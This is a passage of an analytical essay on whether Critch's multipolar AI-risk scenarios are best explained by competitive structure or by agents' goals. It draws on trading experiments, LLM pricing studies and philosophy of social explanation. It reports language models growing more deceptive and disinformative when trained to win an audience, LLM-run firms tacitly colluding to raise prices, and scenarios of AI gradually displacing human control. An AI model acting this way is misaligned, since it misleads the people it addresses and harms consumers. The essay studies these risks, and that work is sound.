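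The answer also depends on which result is measured. The kind of loss-avoiding trader in the market hardly affected who ended up with the goods, but it did affect the prices they paid. Gjerstad and Shachat looked at how widely prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for the constrained random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned from recent offers. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, also found that the average price among random traders can miss its theoretical level when supply and demand are asymmetric.

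### One rule that nobody had noticed

In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all the other offers, and the traders who had made them drew new ones. They mentioned this as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, kept the random traders but changed the rule, so that offers stayed in place and each trader acted only once. With 200 traders, average efficiency fell from 91.0% to 49.7%. The best run under the new rule reached 68.4%, below the worst run under the old one (75.9%).

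One rule made a difference of 41 points, twice the difference between Gode and Sunder's two kinds of program. This supports their view that structure is powerful, but it also shows that "a double auction" is too imprecise a description of the structure that produced their result.

*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* makes it even harder to separate the effects of agents from the effects of rules. According to its abstract, traders that learn are much more efficient than random ones when offers stay in place after a trade, but slightly less efficient when each trade cancels them. Whether learning appears to help therefore depends on which rule an experimenter uses.

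Duffy describes other markets where people have a clear advantage over random traders. In one, each unit sold is immediately replaced by another, so keen buyers never leave the market. Prices among random traders then don't settle, while people easily find a stable price. In another, sellers pay a large cost to take part. People do worse than usual here, but random traders do even worse. Auction rules can therefore substitute for intelligence in some markets, but we can only find out which ones by testing them.

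### Models that learn to win

Random programs stay the same however long they trade, but companies in the Production Web adapt to competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how competitive pressure changes language models. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience in three simulated settings. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

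For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who commented on both messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the comments. GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for harmful content. The table gives the share it flagged under the second method.

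| Content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

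Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. The largest percentage rise was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which increased by 189%, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. The trained models also became more persuasive in most cases. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, the people chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56% of the time.

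This experiment is some evidence for conformity, one of the four ways a result can outlast the agents, because two models from different companies mostly moved in the same direction under the same reward. It doesn't show that the results of competition are independent of the agents, because the training changed the agents. The exception was disinformation on social media, where Llama started far above Qwen and came down while Qwen went up, which cut the gap from 6.1 points to 0.7. Perhaps the audience liked a certain amount of embellishment and both models moved towards it, but with only two models this could easily be a coincidence. On populism, the gap grew from 3.7 points to 4.9.

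It is also unclear how much of the change came from learning what the audience prefers. Qwen's trained sales pitches beat its untrained ones only about half a percentage point more often than chance, yet misrepresentation rose by 40%. To test this, an experimenter could train another copy of Qwen on pitches picked at random. If misrepresentation rose by as much, the audience's preferences would not be the cause.

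### Four companies' models in one market

Lee (2026) ran a more direct test in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, keeping the market the same and changing which models set the prices. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and choose their prices simultaneously in each of 200 periods. Each firm uses a cheap model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. Every model is instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The models see recent prices but can't communicate and aren't told how demand works.

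If every firm sets its best price given the others' current prices, the price is about 1.33 and each firm earns 0.08 per period. If they all charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. Like the boat owners, each firm gains by doing what hurts the group, although here the customers benefit.

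Lee measures collusion by how much of the extra profit the firms capture. With average profit $\bar\pi$, this is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - 0.0815}{0.2011 - 0.0815}.$$

The four firms had the same roles, costs and instructions each time, but the share of the extra profit they captured varied widely with the model they used. They captured 79% when all four used Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT.

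However, the GPT firms' prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away, so hard competition doesn't explain their failure to collude. All four models seem to set prices above the competitive level on average, but the firms' gains range from nothing to 79%. A critic of algorithmic pricing who cares only whether prices exceed the competitive level would find this market fairly agent-agnostic across these models.

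Lee also mixed the models, with two firms using one model and two using another, or one firm using each. Mixing didn't reduce collusion by itself. Markets with Gemini, which starts with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and markets with Claude, which lowers its prices when its rivals do, were less collusive than expected. Two GPT firms were enough to stop any market from settling. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern with models of different sizes, where the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows.

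The firms that raised prices didn't get most of the benefit. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high while its rivals charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts.

These earnings suggest that a result which depends heavily on the agents over 200 periods could hardly depend on them at all once firms are free to replace them. Lee's firms can't change models, but suppose they could, and each switched to whichever model was earning the most. If DeepSeek stayed ahead, every market would end up with four DeepSeek firms, whatever mix it started with. Each firm would then earn about 0.11, compared with 0.18 if all had stayed with Claude, even though every switch had looked profitable. This is a conjecture, since the order of earnings might change as DeepSeek became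 more common.

Evidence from real markets gives some reason to test more than one replacement at a time. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose after both of two local rivals adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Someone who watched a single station switch from people to software would have wrongly concluded that the change made no difference. Replacing boat owners one by one leads to the same mistake.

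### The same models under different rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied the rules as well as the models. Two firms chose how much to produce of two goods, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each left one good mostly to the other. Three pairings used the same model for both firms, and three used models from different developers. Each pairing played under three regimes: one with no rules against collusion, one with a ban written into the models' instructions, and one with a public list of offences and penalties. In the third, software looked for signs of collusion in the market and imposed the listed penalties, but it didn't alter the firms' decisions.

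Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% (about five) of the 90 runs with penalties. The written ban made no reliable difference. Changing the models mattered much less than adding penalties, since, as Lee notes of these results, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

This is nearly the opposite of what Lee found, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sorted runs into tiers of collusion, which can hide differences that a measure of profit would reveal. They also used models from three companies where Lee used four, and their firms chose quantities instead of prices. The safest conclusion is that enforced penalties can have a large effect across several models. Such penalties would be interesting to test in Lee's market, where the models differ more to begin with.

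A written ban is hard to classify as part of the rules or part of the agents, because it applies to every firm, as a law would, but works only by changing what each model tries to do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that telling models to avoid collusion lowered prices in its market, so the ban's failure in *Institutional AI* may not generalize. The budget limit in Gode and Sunder's auction raised the same question of whether a constraint belongs to the agent or to the rules. One test is to treat an instruction as part of the agent if nothing happens to an agent that ignores it.

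Positions can also matter when the model and the rules stay the same. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 runs all five firms in a market. The four largest, with 95% of sales between them, produce less than they would in ordinary competition, which keeps the price up. The smallest produces more. An observer could predict this pattern from the firms' sizes alone, because big firms have more to gain from a high price. The pattern appeared in all three runs of the experiment and fits Gilbert's idea that roles can explain decisions better than particular agents do.

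Changing the structure doesn't always change the result. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, put five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into teams with a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader, and asked them to review a software design containing three errors. Every team found at least one error. In small pilot tests with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of teams that did so fell from 89% in the first round to 11% in the third. The choice of model may have mattered more than the choice of structure here, but because every Claude team succeeded on this measure, it could not show whether one structure was better than another. Fukui also found that hidden coordination changed the agents' private comments. The index used to measure this change was based partly on counting keywords, so it is weak evidence about anything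 beyond the agents' wording.

### Competition on safety between AI developers

All of these markets are small and artificial, and most of the models in them are cheap. Critch's own example of a race to the bottom on safety standards involves real AI companies, which nobody can assign to roles at random, but their published commitments offer some evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and most such measures are still voluntary.

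Twelve companies published such plans in one year. That might look like a result that doesn't depend on the company, and on paper it is the reverse of a race to the bottom, but a framework places little burden on a company until one of its safeguards delays a product. A voluntary framework can also include a clause letting the company relax a safeguard if a rival releases a similar system without one. Such a clause would make competitive pressure part of the framework, because the company's standards would then depend partly on its least careful rival.

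We couldn't tell from even the exact wording of such clauses whether companies in the same position act alike. Suppose five companies have the clause and a sixth releases a dangerous model without safeguards. If all five then relax their own safeguards, their shared position explains a good deal of their behaviour. If only two do, we would want to know how those two differed from the other three. A company without the clause might also relax its safeguards by rewriting its framework, so the comparison should include such companies.

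Changes in the law may be a better test. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions are beginning to require some of these practices by law, which changes the rules but leaves the companies in place. If a company kept a safeguard where the law required it and dropped it elsewhere after a rival did, its values could not explain the difference, because they would be the same in both places.

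## Does it join structural and agent-centred explanation?

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares the agent-focused and agent-agnostic views to biology and chemistry, but he meant only that they don't contradict each other and that each suggests its own way to intervene. Biology and chemistry are more closely related than that, because chemistry can explain how the processes that biologists describe work. A biologist can explain that penicillin cures an infection because bacteria with damaged cell walls burst, and a chemist can explain how the drug's molecules disable the enzyme that builds those walls.

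Two descriptions can be compatible without being connected. A house may have burned down on a Tuesday because of faulty wiring, but the day doesn't explain the fire. So we need to know whether "competition excluded humans" explains anything that a complete list of the companies' decisions would leave out. If it does, we can ask how the competition and the decisions are connected.

### Why the flask cracks

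*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992), by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, the philosopher who proposed virtual selection, challenges the common assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better, other things being equal. Jon Elster, for example, had called detail "an end in itself".

*Social structural explanation*, a review of the philosophical debate, retells Jackson and Pettit's example of a closed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. One explanation is that molecules collided at particular speeds until the glass broke. Another is that the flask was closed and the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit call the second a program explanation, because it gives a higher-level condition that more or less ensures that some lower-level cause will produce the result. The boiling makes it nearly certain that some molecules will strike the glass hard enough to break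 it, but it does not itself strike the glass in addition to them. If the molecules that broke the glass had missed, others would have broken it.

A glassmaker who wants to know why the crack started near the neck needs to know about the molecules, but a laboratory manager who wants fewer broken flasks needs to know that people shouldn't boil water in closed ones. The manager would learn very little from a record of molecular collisions. The "ecumenism" in the paper's title means accepting both kinds of explanation.

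In the Production Web, the higher-level condition is that companies lose business by deciding slowly, and that machines decide faster than people. The lower-level causes are individual decisions, such as a board cancelling its meetings with an automated chief executive or a bank replacing its clerks. Explaining why one bank automated in March and another in June requires looking at the banks themselves. But if the condition really does make such decisions nearly certain, it adds something to the list of decisions, because it is a better guide to whether any bank will employ people in ten years.

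A RAAP is close to a program explanation for processes among many agents, with a control loop added. The flask has no control loop, so if somebody turns down the burner, nothing turns it up again. In version 1c of the story, by contrast, competition between countries undoes the regulators' early success.

Physicists, though, can work out from the speeds of the molecules in the flask that some will hit hard enough. Nobody has done the equivalent for companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* describes a dispute about whether structural explanations always need such an account at the level of individuals, known as microfoundations. Critch's explanation probably does need one, because we can't support it with repeated observations, as we can for boiling flasks. There is only one world economy, and it hasn't yet done what he predicts.

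*Methodological individualism and holism in political science* (List and Spiekermann, 2013) argues that higher-level explanations are necessary when a regularity is robust to changes among the individuals involved. This is very nearly the definition of a RAAP, so the same facts determine whether we need a structural explanation and whether we have a RAAP. Efficiency in Gode and Sunder's auction is robust in this way, as long as the traders avoid losses. Profits in Lee's market are not, since they varied widely with the language model the firms used.

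### One A for fifty students

*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) starts from an example by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 students one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students could have written exams like that and only one could get an A. She got it because her exam was the best in the class.

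If the teacher could give any student any of the three grades, there would be $3^{50}$ possible results, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. Under the curve, there are only

$$50 \times \binom{49}{24} \approx 3 \times 10^{15},$$

which is about one in every 230 million. The students' work decides which of these results comes about, but no amount of studying will produce two As.

Markets can work in a similar way. Imagine that customers give all their orders to the fastest tenth of companies. A company that loses an order can truthfully say that its human managers took too long to reply. But if every company doubled its speed, nine tenths of them would still get no orders. To ease the competition, somebody would have to change how customers choose, for instance by persuading them to treat all replies within a day as equally good. Companies could then keep their human managers without losing orders,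 as long as the managers replied within a day.

Like Gilbert, Haslanger often prefers to explain what people do by the roles they occupy. She also uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. For example, Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he acts at that moment. The structuring cause is that he is her subject and etiquette requires subjects to stand, which explains why he stands up instead of clapping.

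Critch said that both the malfunction and the mutual threats were essential to the catastrophe in Flash War, but he didn't explain how their contributions differed. In Dretske's terms, the malfunction is the triggering cause of the war, and the threats are the structuring cause, because they are the reason a malfunction leads to war.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of cause a social structure is. Lauren Ross, building on Haslanger's work, treats social structure as a causal constraint on what individuals do. *Macrostructural explanation in the social sciences* (2024) uses historical work in quantitative sociology to criticise both the constraint view and the program view. Thalos argues in *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998) that Jackson and Pettit add nothing importantly new to the case for the social sciences' place alongside physics. Critch can avoid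 most of this dispute because his account mainly depends on the claim that other companies in the same position would have done much the same thing.

### Compatible or connected

"Joining" the two views could mean either of two things. In a weak union, both descriptions are true of the same events and each answers questions that the other doesn't. In a strong union, a theory also explains how the structure shapes the agents' goals and how agents with those goals reshape the structure. If $g_t$ stands for the goals of the agents who fill the roles at time $t$, and $s_t$ for the structure, a strong union has to supply two rules:

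$$g_{t+1} = F(g_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = G(g_t, s_t).$$

The definition of a RAAP implies that if $s$ stays the same, the result will be the same for a wide range of $g$, but it supplies neither rule. This implication is enough for a weak union, and program explanation shows why the structural half can be informative.

Critch's stories do contain part of $F$, since the market during the early software boom shapes what the machines pursue long afterwards. El and Zou's experiment is a small example of this, since training language models on an audience's choices made them more misleading in most cases.

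*Social structural explanation* distinguishes structures that work by shaping people's attitudes from structures that have the same effect whatever those attitudes are. For example, segregated neighbourhoods can make people prejudiced. But homeowners who only want stable property values may also support zoning rules that keep poorer people out, which keeps the neighbourhood segregated whether or not they are prejudiced. The more a process works like the zoning example, the less it needs $F$, because the agents' goals make no difference to the result. This independence from agents' goals makes a RAAP useful for the weak union, but it also makes half of the strong union look unnecessary.

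It may become necessary later. According to the review, what people see as normal tends to become what they think is right. A board might stop meeting with its automated chief executive solely to keep up with rivals. Ten years later, its directors might believe that interfering with the machine is irresponsible. If competition then eased, they wouldn't resume the meetings, though someone who had looked only at competition would expect them to.

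Critch says less about $G$. In version 1c, the same competition leads countries to loosen their rules to attract companies. His proposed remedy, mechanism design, requires somebody to choose better rules deliberately. We can't tell from the concept of a RAAP who would have both the motive and the power to do this.

Haslanger gives an example, taken from the philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd, that combines structural and agent-centred explanation. Larry and Lisa are equally talented and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby, can't afford decent childcare and live in a community where women earn on average 75% of what men earn. Unless they have reason to think they are unusual, it makes financial sense for Larry to keep working full time and for Lisa to cut back. Employers notice that many women do this and become less willing to trust women with demanding, well-paid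 jobs. The next couple then faces the same choice for the same reason.

We could describe the Production Web in this way too. A board hands decisions to a machine because its customers want quick answers. The automated company is also a customer, and it now wants quick answers from its own suppliers, which gives their boards a slightly stronger reason to automate. This gives $G$ a definite form, which researchers could test by checking whether the suppliers of newly automated companies automate sooner than similar firms do. Critch's stories suggest this kind of feedback, but a process could be a RAAP without it.

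### Agents who can see it coming

Unlike molecules in a flask that is about to crack, a few governments, AI developers or powerful AI systems might be able to recognise the danger and agree to slow down. Shulman and Davidson argued this, expecting well-advised leaders to strike a deal. Such an agreement is the hardest case for an explanation that is supposed to hold whoever the agents are.

Imagine two AI developers that each earn 6 a year if both of them go slowly and 3 a year if both race. If one races while the other goes slowly, the one that races earns 10 for a year, until the other notices and starts racing too. Let $\delta$ be the value that a developer places on a unit of next year's income, compared with a unit this year. Keeping an agreement to go slowly is worthwhile if

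$$\frac{6}{1-\delta} \ge 10 + \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. If it takes two years to notice the cheating, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.76. If a single year's lead is permanent, so that the cheat earns 10 every year from then on, no amount of patience is enough.

Foresight alone therefore isn't enough to sustain the agreement. The same two developers, with the same goals, may keep it or break it depending on how quickly they can detect cheating and whether a short lead lasts. Critch could fairly count these conditions as features of the structure. But the developers may be able to change them, for example by allowing inspections of their data centres, and whether they want to do that depends on their goals.

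A structural explanation tells us most when many participants would have to act together to change the result, or when those needed would find it hard to agree. On the overfished lake, four of the ten owners would have to stay ashore. In version 1c of the Production Web, most of the countries that compete for the companies' business would presumably have to act together. If only two or three participants are needed, we can't predict the result without knowing what they want.

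Critch's own version 1d has a case like this. The three DAOs that divide the Earth between them can clearly make a bargain that limits competition, and they could have left a fourth sector for humans. Perhaps each DAO would have feared that the others would take it over, but this isn't in the story, and the simplest explanation is that they didn't care.

Critch could reply that powerful agents hold roles too. A president who slows down the national AI programme may lose the next election to a candidate who promises to speed it up, and the head of an AI company may lose the confidence of its investors. Kulveit made a similar point about leaders who serve the institutions they nominally control. This is a good reply for leaders who can be replaced, but it fails for a dictator or an AI system that nobody can remove. If a few of these ran the world, their goals would explain far more of what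 happens than their positions would.

### Who set the curve?

In Garfinkel's example, the students can't change the grading curve, but the teacher chose it and could drop it. Haslanger says that once we identify a structure, we can ask why it exists instead of some other one. A structural critic could complain that Critch doesn't ask this, and that the phrase "competitive pressure" makes an arrangement with owners and beneficiaries sound like a natural condition.

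Such a critic could name many people in the Production Web. The owners of the firms that sell the management assistants collect the fees. Judges and officials made consumer welfare the standard for antitrust cases. Ministers in countries with looser rules invited the companies in, and shareholders could have voted to keep human managers.

Two philosophers discussed in *Social structural explanation* give the complaint more support. Táíwó argues that many social problems are best explained by agenda-setting, in which some people change the incentives others face. Zheng argues that when several factors are jointly necessary for an outcome, we label as causes the ones we are prepared to change and treat the rest as background. On Zheng's view, an analyst who blames competition and takes ownership for granted has made a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

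The best reply is that replacing the beneficiaries might not help. If a government seized the automated companies and put civil servants in charge, the civil servants would still lose orders to faster foreign companies unless they automated too. Identifying the owners would therefore show who had gained from the process without showing how to stop it.

The review's discussion of segregation helps to show why the complaint and the reply can both be reasonable. It separates the causes that created a pattern from the causes that maintain it. Racist officials and lenders helped to create segregated neighbourhoods in the United States. The political scientist Jessica Trounstine argues that once segregationist policies are in place, the beliefs of those who benefit become largely irrelevant, because people with different beliefs have the same reasons to defend their property values. A process can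 therefore depend very little on who its agents are today, even though particular people set it up for their own purposes.

But the reply doesn't cover beneficiaries who work to keep the rules as they are. If the firms that sell management assistants fund a campaign against a law requiring human approval of large contracts, their profits are part of the control loop. The DAOs in version 1d do this openly when they buy off homeowners. The critic is right about these cases, because describing the loop as "competition" and leaving out the lobbying would miss a promising place to break it.

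Being more specific also helps anyone who wants to intervene. On the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, one thing causes another if intervening on the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second. The philosopher Malinsky points out that nobody can intervene on capitalism or patriarchy in this way, because each is a large set of interrelated norms, practices and material conditions. The same is true of competitive pressure, so a government that wants less of it has to change a particular law, tax or type of contract. The objections to that change will soon show the government who set the old terms.

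### People who accept humanity's replacement

Critch's October 2024 essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* gives human attitudes a much larger role. It describes a process he calls industrial dehumanization, in which industries that create and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities and freight, flourish and eventually sustain an economy without people. Meanwhile, industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare, farming and education, decline.

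The essay's probabilities are Critch's own estimates as of that date, and he doesn't derive them from a model. He gave an 80% chance that developers would create AGI before the end of 2029, and about an 85% chance that humanity would not survive the transition. The 85% was the sum of a 35% chance of extinction after people lost control of one of the first AGI systems, and a further 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out. He placed most of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. Excluding the futures in which an early loss of control leads to extinction, the gradual process accounts for 50 of the remaining 65 percentage points, or 77%. Three years earlier, he had put the chance of extinction this century through a competitive race at 10% or more.

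Critch's reason for expecting extinction probably surprised some readers of his earlier work. He wrote that he expected between 1% and 10% of humans to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy, and to gain power from it until AI systems replaced them as well. He called their attitude successionism, meaning that they foresee machines causing human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it. Some might accept it because they think humanity deserves to die for what it has done to other species, others because they see AI systems as humanity's children or love an AI system more than they love people. He also included egoism and shortsightedness among the reasons, and gave tobacco and oil companies as comparisons.

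Shortsightedness fits the definition badly, since a shortsighted person may not foresee extinction. The evidence is also thin. Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who were not a random sample. A developer who says in conversation that humanity should make way for AI might also behave differently if the decision were real.

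If Critch is right, the preferences of some humans are back near the centre of the explanation. They were never completely absent, since his 2021 post quotes a passage from AI Impacts, a research group, in which a man called Bob gets a great business while a misaligned AI system gets the future. Bob and the system choose this outcome together, and it requires both his misuse and its misalignment. In the 2024 essay, misalignment is no longer necessary, because AI systems could perfectly obey people who don't care whether humanity survives. Christiano had asked how a company full of loyal machines could stop serving its owners. Critch can now answer that the machines might go on serving them, but that some owners wouldn't mind if everyone died.

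A structural account is still needed to explain how such a small minority could prevail. If successionists began with 10% of the world's wealth, their wealth would have to grow relative to everyone else's by about 25% a year to reach half within a decade, or by about 58% a year if they began with 1%. These advantages are much bigger than the small handicaps Christiano had in mind when he discussed the cost of looking after people. Successionists could need a smaller advantage if they started out rich, as many AI developers are, or if other people copied their methods.

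This account comes closer to a strong union than anything in the 2021 post. Some people's goals make them willing to build an economy without humans, that economy makes them more powerful, and their power helps them weaken the industries and laws that stand in the way. But the account also makes the process less agnostic, because the process depends heavily on there being some successionists, even if it may not matter which of them build the machine economy. If all the successionists changed their minds, the essay's main reason for expecting extinction would disappear.

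A commenter on the essay doubted that political will would be the problem, since people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The commenter thought it would be harder to convince them that extinction was coming and to agree on what would prevent it, and that AI could help with both. This objection is strong when applied to people who openly want humanity to end, because they would have few allies. It is weaker for egoists and shortsighted people, who don't have to announce any plan and can do business with everyone else.

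### What each view predicts about remedies

The three explanations lead to different expectations about the same measures.

| Remedy | If AI systems' goals are the main cause | If competition is the main cause | If people who accept replacement are the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align each AI system with its principal | Removes most of the danger | Helps little while faster companies win the orders | Makes AI systems obey those people too |
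| Ease competition | Buys time to correct the systems' goals | Removes most of the danger | Slows the minority's growth |
| Bargains among firms or states | Fail if the systems deceive the parties | Last if cheating is easy to detect and a short lead doesn't last | Fail if that minority controls one of the parties |
| Protect industries that serve humans | Does little to stop a misaligned system | Keeps some companies dependent on human customers | Gives other people money and allies |

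These predictions could be tested if AI systems do become reliably obedient. If people's influence over companies stopped falling at about the same time, misaligned goals would probably have been the main cause. If it kept falling in nearly every company, including those whose owners were trying to keep control, competition would be the better explanation. If it fell mainly in companies whose owners didn't mind, the owners' choices might explain it. But all three might contribute, and an owner who had lost control might pretend to have given it up willingly.

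Critch admits that easing competition needs more work before it is a usable proposal. Researchers would have to establish how much competitive pressure is tolerable in each industry, and what evidence would convince the people involved that a new way of dealing with one another was more cooperative than the old one. The answers would presumably be very different for a grain market and a market for military drones.

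In 2024 he put most of his effort into protecting industries that serve humans. He wanted people to keep these industries permanently, and described this as regulatory capture by humanity, with humans acting as a special interest group relative to machines. Companies that make money from living, healthy people would have a commercial reason to support laws that keep people alive. These companies would also have to gain enough from AI over about five years for humans to keep pace with machines. He also favoured laws that require human involvement in industry and social movements that celebrate humanity, but thought business was the more neglected approach.

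Critch chose healthcare partly because he expected it to cause less international tension than other industries. If China developed much better medicine than the United States, Americans would probably worry less than if it developed much better education or entertainment, which they might regard as propaganda. Developers working in healthcare also have to work out how AI can look after people while respecting their autonomy and consent. Critch has a commercial interest in the argument because he co-founded a start-up that uses AI to help patients, though he also presents the company as an attempt to act on his own advice.

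Another commenter asked how humans could sustain this kind of regulatory capture without the economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that humans would have to keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He thought patients still had some of that power because they are the final consumers of healthcare. But that influence depends on money. A hospital company will lobby for its patients as long as they, or a government acting for them, can pay. If people lost their wages and nothing replaced that income, the company would lose its customers and with them its reason to lobby, and its shareholders might do better by selling the site for a data centre.
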